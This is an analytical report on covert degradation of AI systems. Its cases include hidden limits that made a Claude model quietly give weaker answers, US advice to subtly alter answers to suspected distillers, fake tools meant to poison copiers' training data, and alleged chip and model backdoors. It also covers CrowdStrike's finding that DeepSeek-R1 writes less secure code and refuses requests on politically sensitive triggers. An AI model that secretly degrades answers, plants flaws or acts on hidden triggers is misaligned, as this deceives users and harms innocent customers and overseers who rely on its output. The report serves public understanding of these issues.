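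The essay asks why Anthropic did not also use hidden limits against hackers if they are harder to evade. One possible answer is that a weakened reply could still help someone carry out a cyberattack, so blocking the request is safer. With AI development, Anthropic only wanted to give less help.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that every AI company invisibly restrains some of its models' outputs, for example to keep them from writing sexual or violent material. A reader can usually notice the effect in a tame story, but a programmer may not realise that a design is mediocre. The review still concludes that the secrecy was a serious mistake, because fear of sabotage would affect far more queries than the limits did. It argues that if 3 per cent of queries came from people who feared sabotage, that would do more damage than openly switching 0.3 per cent of queries to a weaker model, which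 is ten times the share that the hidden limits affected.

### The apology and the change to visible limits

On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company revised the system card the next day.

Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. In its apps, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and the user would see a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 would get a refusal with a reason, or could choose an automatic switch to another model. Anthropic warned that visible limits are easier to work around, so it would have to block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

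One commenter on the essay soon reported such a case. The system switched him to Opus 4.8 while he was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the work was good and that he would not have noticed the switch without being notified. This is one anecdote, but it supports the critics' point that users cannot easily detect a weaker answer.

The change satisfied only some critics. Willison welcomed it but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, had asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic did not use a visible classifier, as it did in other areas. He praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

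The revised system card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase that apparent distress. Even a company with full control of the weights seems to need some care to weaken a model in one subject without causing obvious symptoms.

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The summary and introduction of that model's *System Card* (2026) give biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas and do not mention frontier model development. This does not prove that Anthropic has lifted the restriction, since its launch post for Fable 5 also left out the hidden limits while they were in force. The weaker model that takes over restricted requests has also changed. According to a later Anthropic post on biology, Fable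 5 passes restricted requests in that field to the newer Opus 5.

### Whether this was covert degradation of a rival

Anthropic weakened its own product and did not touch any competitor's weights, data or computers. A competitor that received poor help but did not rely on it would have been about as well off as one that did not use Fable 5. But suppose a company asked Fable 5 how to divide a training run among its chips, adopted the mediocre design it suggested and spent 10 per cent more on computing than it needed to. Its loss would have been about the same as from minor sabotage.

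Some critics feared that Fable 5 might go further and insert faults into their code. The original passage said that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", and there is no public evidence that it planted errors. Anthropic described only a less effective assistant, which is different from one that gives false results, as the Fast16 malware did when it altered engineers' nuclear simulations.

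The secrecy was also partial. Competitors knew that the policy existed and who was behind it, so they could switch to another model, but they could not know which of their requests it affected. Each weakened answer to a competitor was therefore a mild form of covert degradation, but the policy as a whole was closer to an open refusal to help.

Anthropic announced that some answers would be worse without saying which, and this led people, including researchers whom the limits might never have affected, to doubt all of them. A state that threatened sabotage might welcome such doubt, but Anthropic evidently did not want it, since it depended on customers' trust and had confidentially filed for a stock market listing about a week earlier.

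The hidden limits lasted a few days at most, and there is no public sign that they slowed any competitor. The public learned of them because Anthropic had described them in its system card. If a developer adopted the same policy without disclosing it, customers would have to suspect it before they could test for it, and even if they found weaker answers, they could not tell from the test whether the developer had weakened them deliberately.

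## Distillation: the US advice to alter answers given to suspected Chinese copiers

Three months after Anthropic gave up the hidden limits in Fable 5, American security agencies advised developers to secretly weaken some answers, this time for particular customers, whatever they asked about. The targets were Chinese companies that the agencies accused of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

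### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

The accusations became detailed on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese start-up, MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

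Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another.

The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not look odd by itself. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all exercising the same skill. It says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,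 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

All three companies wanted Claude's reasoning, its programming or its ability to use software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude mark answers against a scoring guide, in effect using Claude as an examiner while training its own model.

According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers. Neither company is a neutral witness, since both compete with the firms they accuse. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* criticizes Anthropic's phrase "distillation attacks" for attaching a sinister word to a method that every large developer uses.

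Anthropic also said it was working on safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It did not explain how the safeguards would work.

### Fake tools in the Claude Code source

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the full, readable source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Programmers found a setting in it called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. With the setting on, Claude Code attached a note to its requests, asking Anthropic's servers to add "fake tools" to Claude's instructions.

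A tool here is a function the model can call, for instance to search a folder or run a program. The apparent purpose was to spoil the data of anyone who recorded Claude Code sessions to train a competing model. A model trained on these recordings might try to call tools that do not exist, and its work would stall whenever it did.

The code proves that somebody at Anthropic built this mechanism and that the company could switch it on remotely. It does not show how often Anthropic used it, or against whom. Only the program that runs on customers' computers leaked, so outsiders cannot see what the servers did with the note or what the fake tools looked like. There is also no public evidence that a fake tool ended up in a competitor's training data or damaged a model.

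A careful copier could easily have avoided the trap. The note was sent with the customer's own request, so a small program between the customer and Anthropic could have deleted it. The trap also worked only in sessions that went directly from Claude Code to Anthropic, but the networks Anthropic had described in February used other companies' cloud platforms as well.

A second setting in the same code, which applied only to Anthropic's own staff, replaced Claude's text between tool calls with summaries. Anyone who recorded the traffic would have received less information but nothing false. The fake tools, by contrast, were false information that Anthropic apparently meant a copier's model to learn.

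### What the security agencies recommended

On 23 April, shortly before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing, White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios wrote a memo accusing China of an industrial-scale campaign. He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and tricks that made models expose proprietary information, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also warned that copiers can release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

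According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Kratsios planned for the government to share information with companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. He also accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the industry. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

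On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They recommend that American developers improve detection, share intelligence with one another, and "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to reduce the copiers' gains.

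The advice is less clear about how sure a developer should be before it alters answers. The agencies' summary refers to suspected attempts, while *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) gives the threshold as "high-confidence" malicious requests. The detailed advice, as described in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, seems to have two levels. When developers suspect copying, they can vary their responses, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct information by different routes, introduce stylistic inconsistencies, or pass the request to a weaker model. When copying is confirmed, they can alter responses, apparently without the same limits on how they do so.

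The user is not told about the switch at either level. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies' reason is that a copier who knew about it could find a way around it. In June, Anthropic had defended its hidden limits on similar grounds. The agencies made an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom developers should tell about any change. This would prevent a weakened model from distorting official tests, as long as the developer knows who the testers are.

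TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that the government is encouraging companies to degrade service for people they have proved nothing against, and that whenever a company is mistaken, an ordinary customer gets worse answers and has no way of knowing.

Such mistakes could be common even with a good detector. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 copiers and 999 innocent customers. Innocent customers who are blocked will complain and can get their accounts back, but most of those who are secretly given worse answers will never complain, so the developer will not learn how often its detector is wrong.

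The advisory's warning signs include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A company that runs automated software tests overnight could show all three. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* notes that the agencies rely on a combination of signals because any one might mean nothing. That should reduce errors, but SecureWorld points out that a large business customer or a benchmarking project can still look very much like a copier.

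### How a worse answer becomes a worse model

Each training step makes the copier's model slightly more likely to produce the text the copier has collected. The training program does not check whether that text is good, so the copy learns the original's mistakes and omissions along with its skills.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) explains that reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, teach a copy more than questions and answers alone. For example, if a question asks for the speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours, a full trace shows the copy that it should divide the distance by the time to get 72 kilometres an hour. If the developer removes the steps, the copy still receives correct answers but needs many more examples to learn how to calculate them.

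Switching a suspected copier to a weaker model limits how capable the copy can become, because the copier is imitating an older system that it believes is the developer's best. Varying the method used to reach a correct answer has a less certain effect. The copy may need more examples to master any one method, but it may also benefit from seeing several.

Besides training its model to imitate Claude's answers, a copier can use Claude to grade the model's own answers, as DeepSeek allegedly did, and reinforce those that Claude approves. If Claude secretly reversed a random 10 per cent of its verdicts, the other 90 per cent would outweigh them, and on average the training would still push in the right direction with 80 per cent of its normal strength. The copier would lose time but still end up with a better model. To teach the model a lasting bad habit, Claude's developer would have to make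 Claude's errors consistent, for instance by having it always prefer programs with a certain flaw.

Altered answers can raise a copier's costs even if it finds them all. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can get. If a developer degrades 30 per cent of the answers, a copier that throws those away has to buy 43 per cent more answers to get the same amount of good data.

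The agencies say that Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and switch automatically to other routes when a developer blocks them. A copier could check for altered answers in simple ways, such as mixing in problems to which it knows the answers, running the programs it receives, or sending the same question through several accounts and comparing the replies.

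| Change to the answers | What the copy would lose | How a copier might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | The steps that lead to an answer | Replies become shorter on average |
| Different correct routes | A consistent method to imitate | Hard to notice, since good models vary too |
| Inconsistent style | A uniform way of writing | Easy to notice, and another model could rewrite the text |
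| A weaker model | The best answers to hard problems | Scores on known problems fall |
| Random noise in the outputs | Precision | Repeated questions get unusually different replies |

The last of these comes from differential privacy, a set of methods that add controlled noise to data so that outsiders cannot reconstruct the underlying information. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest it but warn that stronger protection can make a model less accurate.

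Changes that a developer makes to its answers may be too small to do much harm if they are too small for the copier to notice, because a program that passes the copier's tests is probably good enough to train on. But automatic tests tend to miss some faults, such as poor security or code that is hard to maintain. These faults would get into the copied model, and from there into the work of people who use it.

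A copier can also reduce the damage by learning from several models. If a quarter of its data came from Claude and Anthropic made that quarter useless, the other three quarters would remain. This is one reason the agencies want developers to share what they know. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues for government intervention, including minimum standards of defence across the industry, partly because a copier could otherwise move to the least protected provider.

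### Problems in the agencies' evidence

The advisory is the most detailed public accusation so far, but some of its details cannot be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after both, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

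Later versions explain some of this. DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025 and several new versions of V3, up to V3.2 in December. A late V3 could have learned from GPT-5, which came out in August, but the May R1 could not. The dates the agencies give for the collection do not fit either. "Mid-2025" might include August, but the list also contains Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The agencies may have combined records from different periods under the names of DeepSeek's two most famous models. That would be a careless mistake in a document that asks companies to act against particular firms, though it would not mean that the copying never happened.

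The Moonshot list also has oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot needed no false accounts to train on its answers. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Kratsios made the same charge in June. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so on that account Moonshot had at most three weeks to copy it. This is possible, given how fast MiniMax reportedly moved to a new Claude model, but the short time suggests that Fable 5 contributed to the last stages of Kimi K3's training and not to most of its abilities.

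The agencies also say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek took from American models. DeepSeek's technical report had presented the figure as the cost of the final training run alone, excluding earlier research and experiments. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no accounting of their own.

Their more important claim is that distillation forms the core of these companies' development and is "not merely a supplement". The number of exchanges cannot establish this. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted for DeepSeek could make a real difference in post-training but would be a trivial part of the text used for pre-training. The count covers only Claude and only what Anthropic detected. Even a complete count would not show how good the Chinese models would have been without the copying.

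The statement that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness" is also an inference. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop reads the agencies as saying that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

The general charge of copying is much better supported than the list of models. Anthropic and OpenAI made the charge separately and described similar methods, and Anthropic says it traced accounts to named people. The advisory adds less confirmation than it seems to, because Anthropic had already published some of its details, such as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. It seems very likely that the companies copied on a large scale, but how much they gained is unknown.

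### Beijing's reply

China rejected the accusations the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning of the foreign ministry, who urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. TNW reports that Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the charges a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

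Neither reply addresses the accounts, the resellers or the prompts, and the six companies did not respond to TNW's requests for comment. But the agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, and Americans have also used it on competitors. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. According to CyberScoop, the American developers also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

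American officials disagreed about how much the copying matters. Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, warned that it threatened to close the gap between American and Chinese companies. On the day the advisory came out, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Both could be right, since a company that learns mainly from a rival's answers can come close to the rival but will find it hard to overtake. If so, distillation is more likely to shrink the American lead than to end it.

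China has fewer opportunities to alter the answers American firms receive. Most of the accused companies publish the weights of their best models, and once an American firm runs those weights on its own computers, the Chinese developer can no longer change the answers. The developer could alter only the answers it serves from its own computers, or tamper with the weights before publishing them, which would affect everyone who uses them.

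### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99 per cent fall

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had made large-scale copying much harder. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that copiers were now obtaining 90 to 99 per cent fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond.

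KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three measures behind the fall in attacks that Anthropic reports. The first restricts where Claude's reasoning can be used. Customers can carry a protected trace of that reasoning from one request to the next, which copiers had presumably learned to exploit. New accounts can no longer edit some parts of an earlier conversation with Anthropic's latest models, and older models, which are easier to trick, can no longer read traces from newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

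For the second measure, Anthropic trained two classifiers to recognise attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. For the third, it links accounts through signs such as similar wording, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, so that it can ban a whole network. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an operation began.

Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent, the rate used in the example above, where innocent customers outnumbered copiers. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests its filters block, to make repeated attempts expensive. A customer blocked by mistake can therefore be charged for a refusal, but at least knows about it. Anthropic says it has given up revenue from trillions of tokens that copiers would have bought.

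Anthropic made these measurements itself, and nobody independent has audited them. They count only reasoning taken from Claude. KultureGeek observes that a fall on Anthropic's platform does not rule out that the copiers are still trying or have moved to other providers. The copying of final answers, which also have some value for training, may have fallen less.

If the figures are roughly right, they weaken the argument for altering answers in secret. The agencies recommended secrecy because copiers would evade a defence they noticed. But Anthropic claims to have stopped at least 90 per cent of the extraction by withholding information, refusing requests and closing accounts, and copiers can notice and probe most of these measures. It may also be altering some answers without saying so, as the leaked code suggests it once considered, but it did not credit that for the fall in extraction.

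### Defence of a product or sabotage of a rival

An American developer that alters its answers never enters a Chinese company's computers. The copier has disguised its identity, broken the terms of service and chosen to train on whatever it received. It can avoid all the harm by producing its own data. The developer owes it no particular quality of answer, and the copier could have expected the risk that secretly shortened reasoning would cost it money.

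The law gives developers few other remedies. According to a LawAI commentary, a trade secret must be something its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from Claude. A developer could argue that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more than a normal customer would learn, or that the copier extracted hidden instructions, but the outcome would be uncertain. Even a developer that won in an American court might have trouble collecting damages in China.

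Those who consider this sabotage can point to the purpose of the secrecy. A developer that only wants to stop the copying can block the account. If it instead keeps the account open and secretly returns worse answers, the rival keeps paying for data it would reject if it knew, and may spend weeks of scarce computing power training on it. Wasting a rival's training run goes beyond protecting the product, and is what a saboteur would want to do.

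Altered answers would also harm people who aren't copying the model. The resellers mix copiers with unrelated customers, so a student in Shanghai who uses Claude through the same network would get the same worse answers. ABC News reports that Kimi K3 has been gaining users in the United States, so American businesses could also end up with faults that an American developer planted in a Chinese model.

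Whether altering answers counts as defence or sabotage depends largely on whether the answers are merely less useful or actually false. A copier given shorter reasoning or answers from a weaker model gains less than it hoped, but its own model is no worse than if it had never copied. Most of what the agencies reportedly suggest is of this kind, and for suspected copiers they describe giving correct information reached by a different route. It seems fair to call this defence, although the customer is deceived about what it is paying for. False answers can make the copier's model worse than if it had collected nothing, and a developer that plants them is poisoning a rival's training data, even if the rival chose to collect the answers. The fake tools in the Claude Code source would belong in this category if Anthropic ever used them as they seem intended, and the advice about confirmed copiers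 is loose enough to allow similar methods.

The government's involvement makes the advice more than a company's security policy. Three US agencies have publicly asked companies to make the AI of six named foreign competitors worse than it would otherwise be, by means those competitors are not supposed to notice. This is not covert action in the American legal sense, because the agencies published the advice under their own names, but a Chinese official could call it a policy of covert degradation without much exaggeration. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users now also have reason to doubt the answers they get, as Fable 5's customers did in June.

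Developers who care more about proving copying than punishing it can watermark their answers, which *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes as the main alternative to making answers harder to learn from. The developer adds a faint statistical pattern that a model trained on the answers will pick up, and can later check a competitor's model for it. A watermark would not slow the copier down, but it need not make anyone's answers noticeably worse, and it could provide better evidence of who copied what than the September list does.

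## Unproven accusations about chips, models and campaigns against data centres

American agencies could point to millions of exchanges and networks of accounts when they accused Chinese companies of copying. Other accusations of interference with AI rest on much less evidence. They concern an American chip, a Chinese model, an American supplier to the Pentagon and Chinese propaganda about data centres. In these disputes, no one has shown that a rival's AI became worse, but at least one supplier has lost a large customer.

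### China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip sold in China. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the CAC asked Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and submit supporting material. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator feared someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It called these "backdoor" risks. A hardware backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to gain access to a device.

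The CAC gave two grounds for concern. The first was that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to reveal their location. In May, Representative Bill Foster had proposed a bill that would require Nvidia to build in tracking functions to prevent smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). The second, according to TRT World, was that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The CAC did not name the experts or cite a test of an H20.

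Neither ground shows that the H20 had a backdoor. A bill to require tracking suggests, if anything, that the chips did not already have it. And engineers may know how to build a remote shutdown without having put one in this chip.

A location check also does not have to give anyone control of the chip. A server in a known place could send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. A remote shutdown would be more dangerous, because the chip would have to obey an outside command, but the owner would notice at once. Covert degradation would require the chip to make small errors that the owner did not notice, and the CAC did not allege that.

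Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", CTV News reports. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because the chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that Nvidia writes. The regulator asked the company to prove that the chip has no backdoors, which is nearly impossible for a product this complicated.

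The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. The CAC may have wanted to check the chips before they arrived in large numbers, or Beijing may have wanted to push buyers towards Chinese chips. The timing fits both explanations. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But any Chinese company that bought H20s afterwards knew the regulator had doubts about them.

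### Politically sensitive words and insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment behind the suspicion about DeepSeek. Researchers tested whether politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure programs. They gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about who the program was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet. They tried 121 combinations of these details and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 responses per model.

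The researchers ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. A second language model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on a sample of 85 programs that a person had also scored.

When the prompt had no added phrase, 19 per cent of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The difference is about one more vulnerable program in every 12. This is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

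Each combination of phrases produced only 250 programs, so the comparison is between roughly 68 vulnerable programs and 48. CrowdStrike calls several of its differences statistically significant, but in describing its method it doesn't mention correcting for testing so many combinations. If none of the phrases had any effect, about six of the 120 combinations would still pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because the phrases CrowdStrike names as significant concern related subjects: Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

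R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then answered only with an apology. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", and the term appeared in the headline of Bushell-Embling's *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (2025). CrowdStrike had found a tendency to refuse, which is part of the weights and needs no signal from anyone, but the term might lead a reader to conclude that somebody in China can turn the model off.

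CrowdStrike offers an innocent explanation for the insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to treat certain subjects as bad. The model may then have behaved badly in general whenever those subjects came up, including when it was programming. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that results from narrow training. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, but says it lacks enough information to determine the cause.

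The choice of subjects supports the innocent explanation. A saboteur who wanted to harm the United States would have had little reason to pick Tibet. CrowdStrike also tried phrases that named large American companies, government organisations and critical infrastructure, but its examples of significant effects are groups and places that are politically sensitive in China. A saboteur would also have little reason to make the model refuse requests openly, since this draws attention to it. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the finding alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The comparison is a reminder that political bias in a model need not be part of a foreign operation.

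A Uyghur organisation that uses R1 suffers the same harm whatever DeepSeek intended. In one test, the researchers asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur group, and it built one that let any visitor open the page for managing members' accounts. The websites it built for a football fan club had much less serious flaws. A smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 often showed the bias more strongly than R1 did. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks.

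### The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude

The largest dispute of this kind was between the American government and Anthropic, an American company. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used special versions of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

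On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The written justification, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, is dated 2 March, three days later.

Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also feared that the model would get worse as Anthropic gave it new data. If a supplier hid such actions from its customer, it would be covertly degrading the customer's AI.

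Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model the Pentagon is already using, and the government did not rebut it. Anthropic also cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model. The weights do not change by themselves. Anthropic can offer a replacement, but the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each new version before anyone uses it.

S&P Global reports that, at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic loses control of a model once it has delivered it. But he argued that the company might tamper with future updates, because trust had broken down during the negotiations. Judge Rita Lin asked why somebody who questioned the government's plans would be likely to "build in a kill switch". On 26 March, she temporarily blocked the government's measures but made clear that the Pentagon could still switch to another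 supplier (Lin, 2026).

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She did not believe officials feared sabotage. Shortly before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael told the company in an email that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

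The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a risk under another law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that ban on 25 September. The two laws define the risk differently, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
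|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must have hostile intent | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

By the time of the appeal, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges also relied on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic later fixed the problem. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental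 black box" at the oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November.

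Both courts considered whether the Pentagon could lawfully act on its suspicion, and neither found that Anthropic had tampered with anything. The Pentagon's best argument, made by Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their red lines. The argument does not depend on sabotage, because a commander could reasonably object to needing that permission even if he trusted the company completely.

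The fear of hidden changes also has some basis. In June 2026, three months after the memo, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would secretly give weaker answers to some requests. Anthropic could change that commercial service itself, but it could not change the Pentagon's version after delivery. A supplier could still plant a backdoor before delivery, and tests might miss it, since nobody has a reliable way to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. But any supplier could do this, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic was more likely to do so than the others.

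### Chinese accounts in the argument over data centres

A state could also slow a rival's AI by turning the public against the data centres it runs in. In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American group that promotes cryptocurrency, accused foreign actors of doing this. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* (2026) used the institute's report to argue that groups aligned with the Chinese Communist Party were coordinating opposition behind the scenes. Others claimed that China was paying some of the activists, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

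OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on 10 June, gave better evidence of a Chinese operation. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote instructions in simplified Chinese. They asked for comments in English, in the voices of ordinary Americans, that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips, based on a real newspaper report, about the auctions that help set power prices. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the material with links to genuine news stories.

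OpenAI thinks the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. This link to Beijing is weaker than some of the coverage suggested, because a contractor may choose its own topics to please a client. OpenAI does not say the central government ordered the campaign.

The campaign seems to have achieved very little. OpenAI found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the operators' activity, and does not claim that it changed public opinion. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said the debate already existed. OpenAI is not neutral, since it needs data centres and says that another network, probably Chinese, spread false claims about OpenAI's security. But these interests make its report that the campaign failed more believable.

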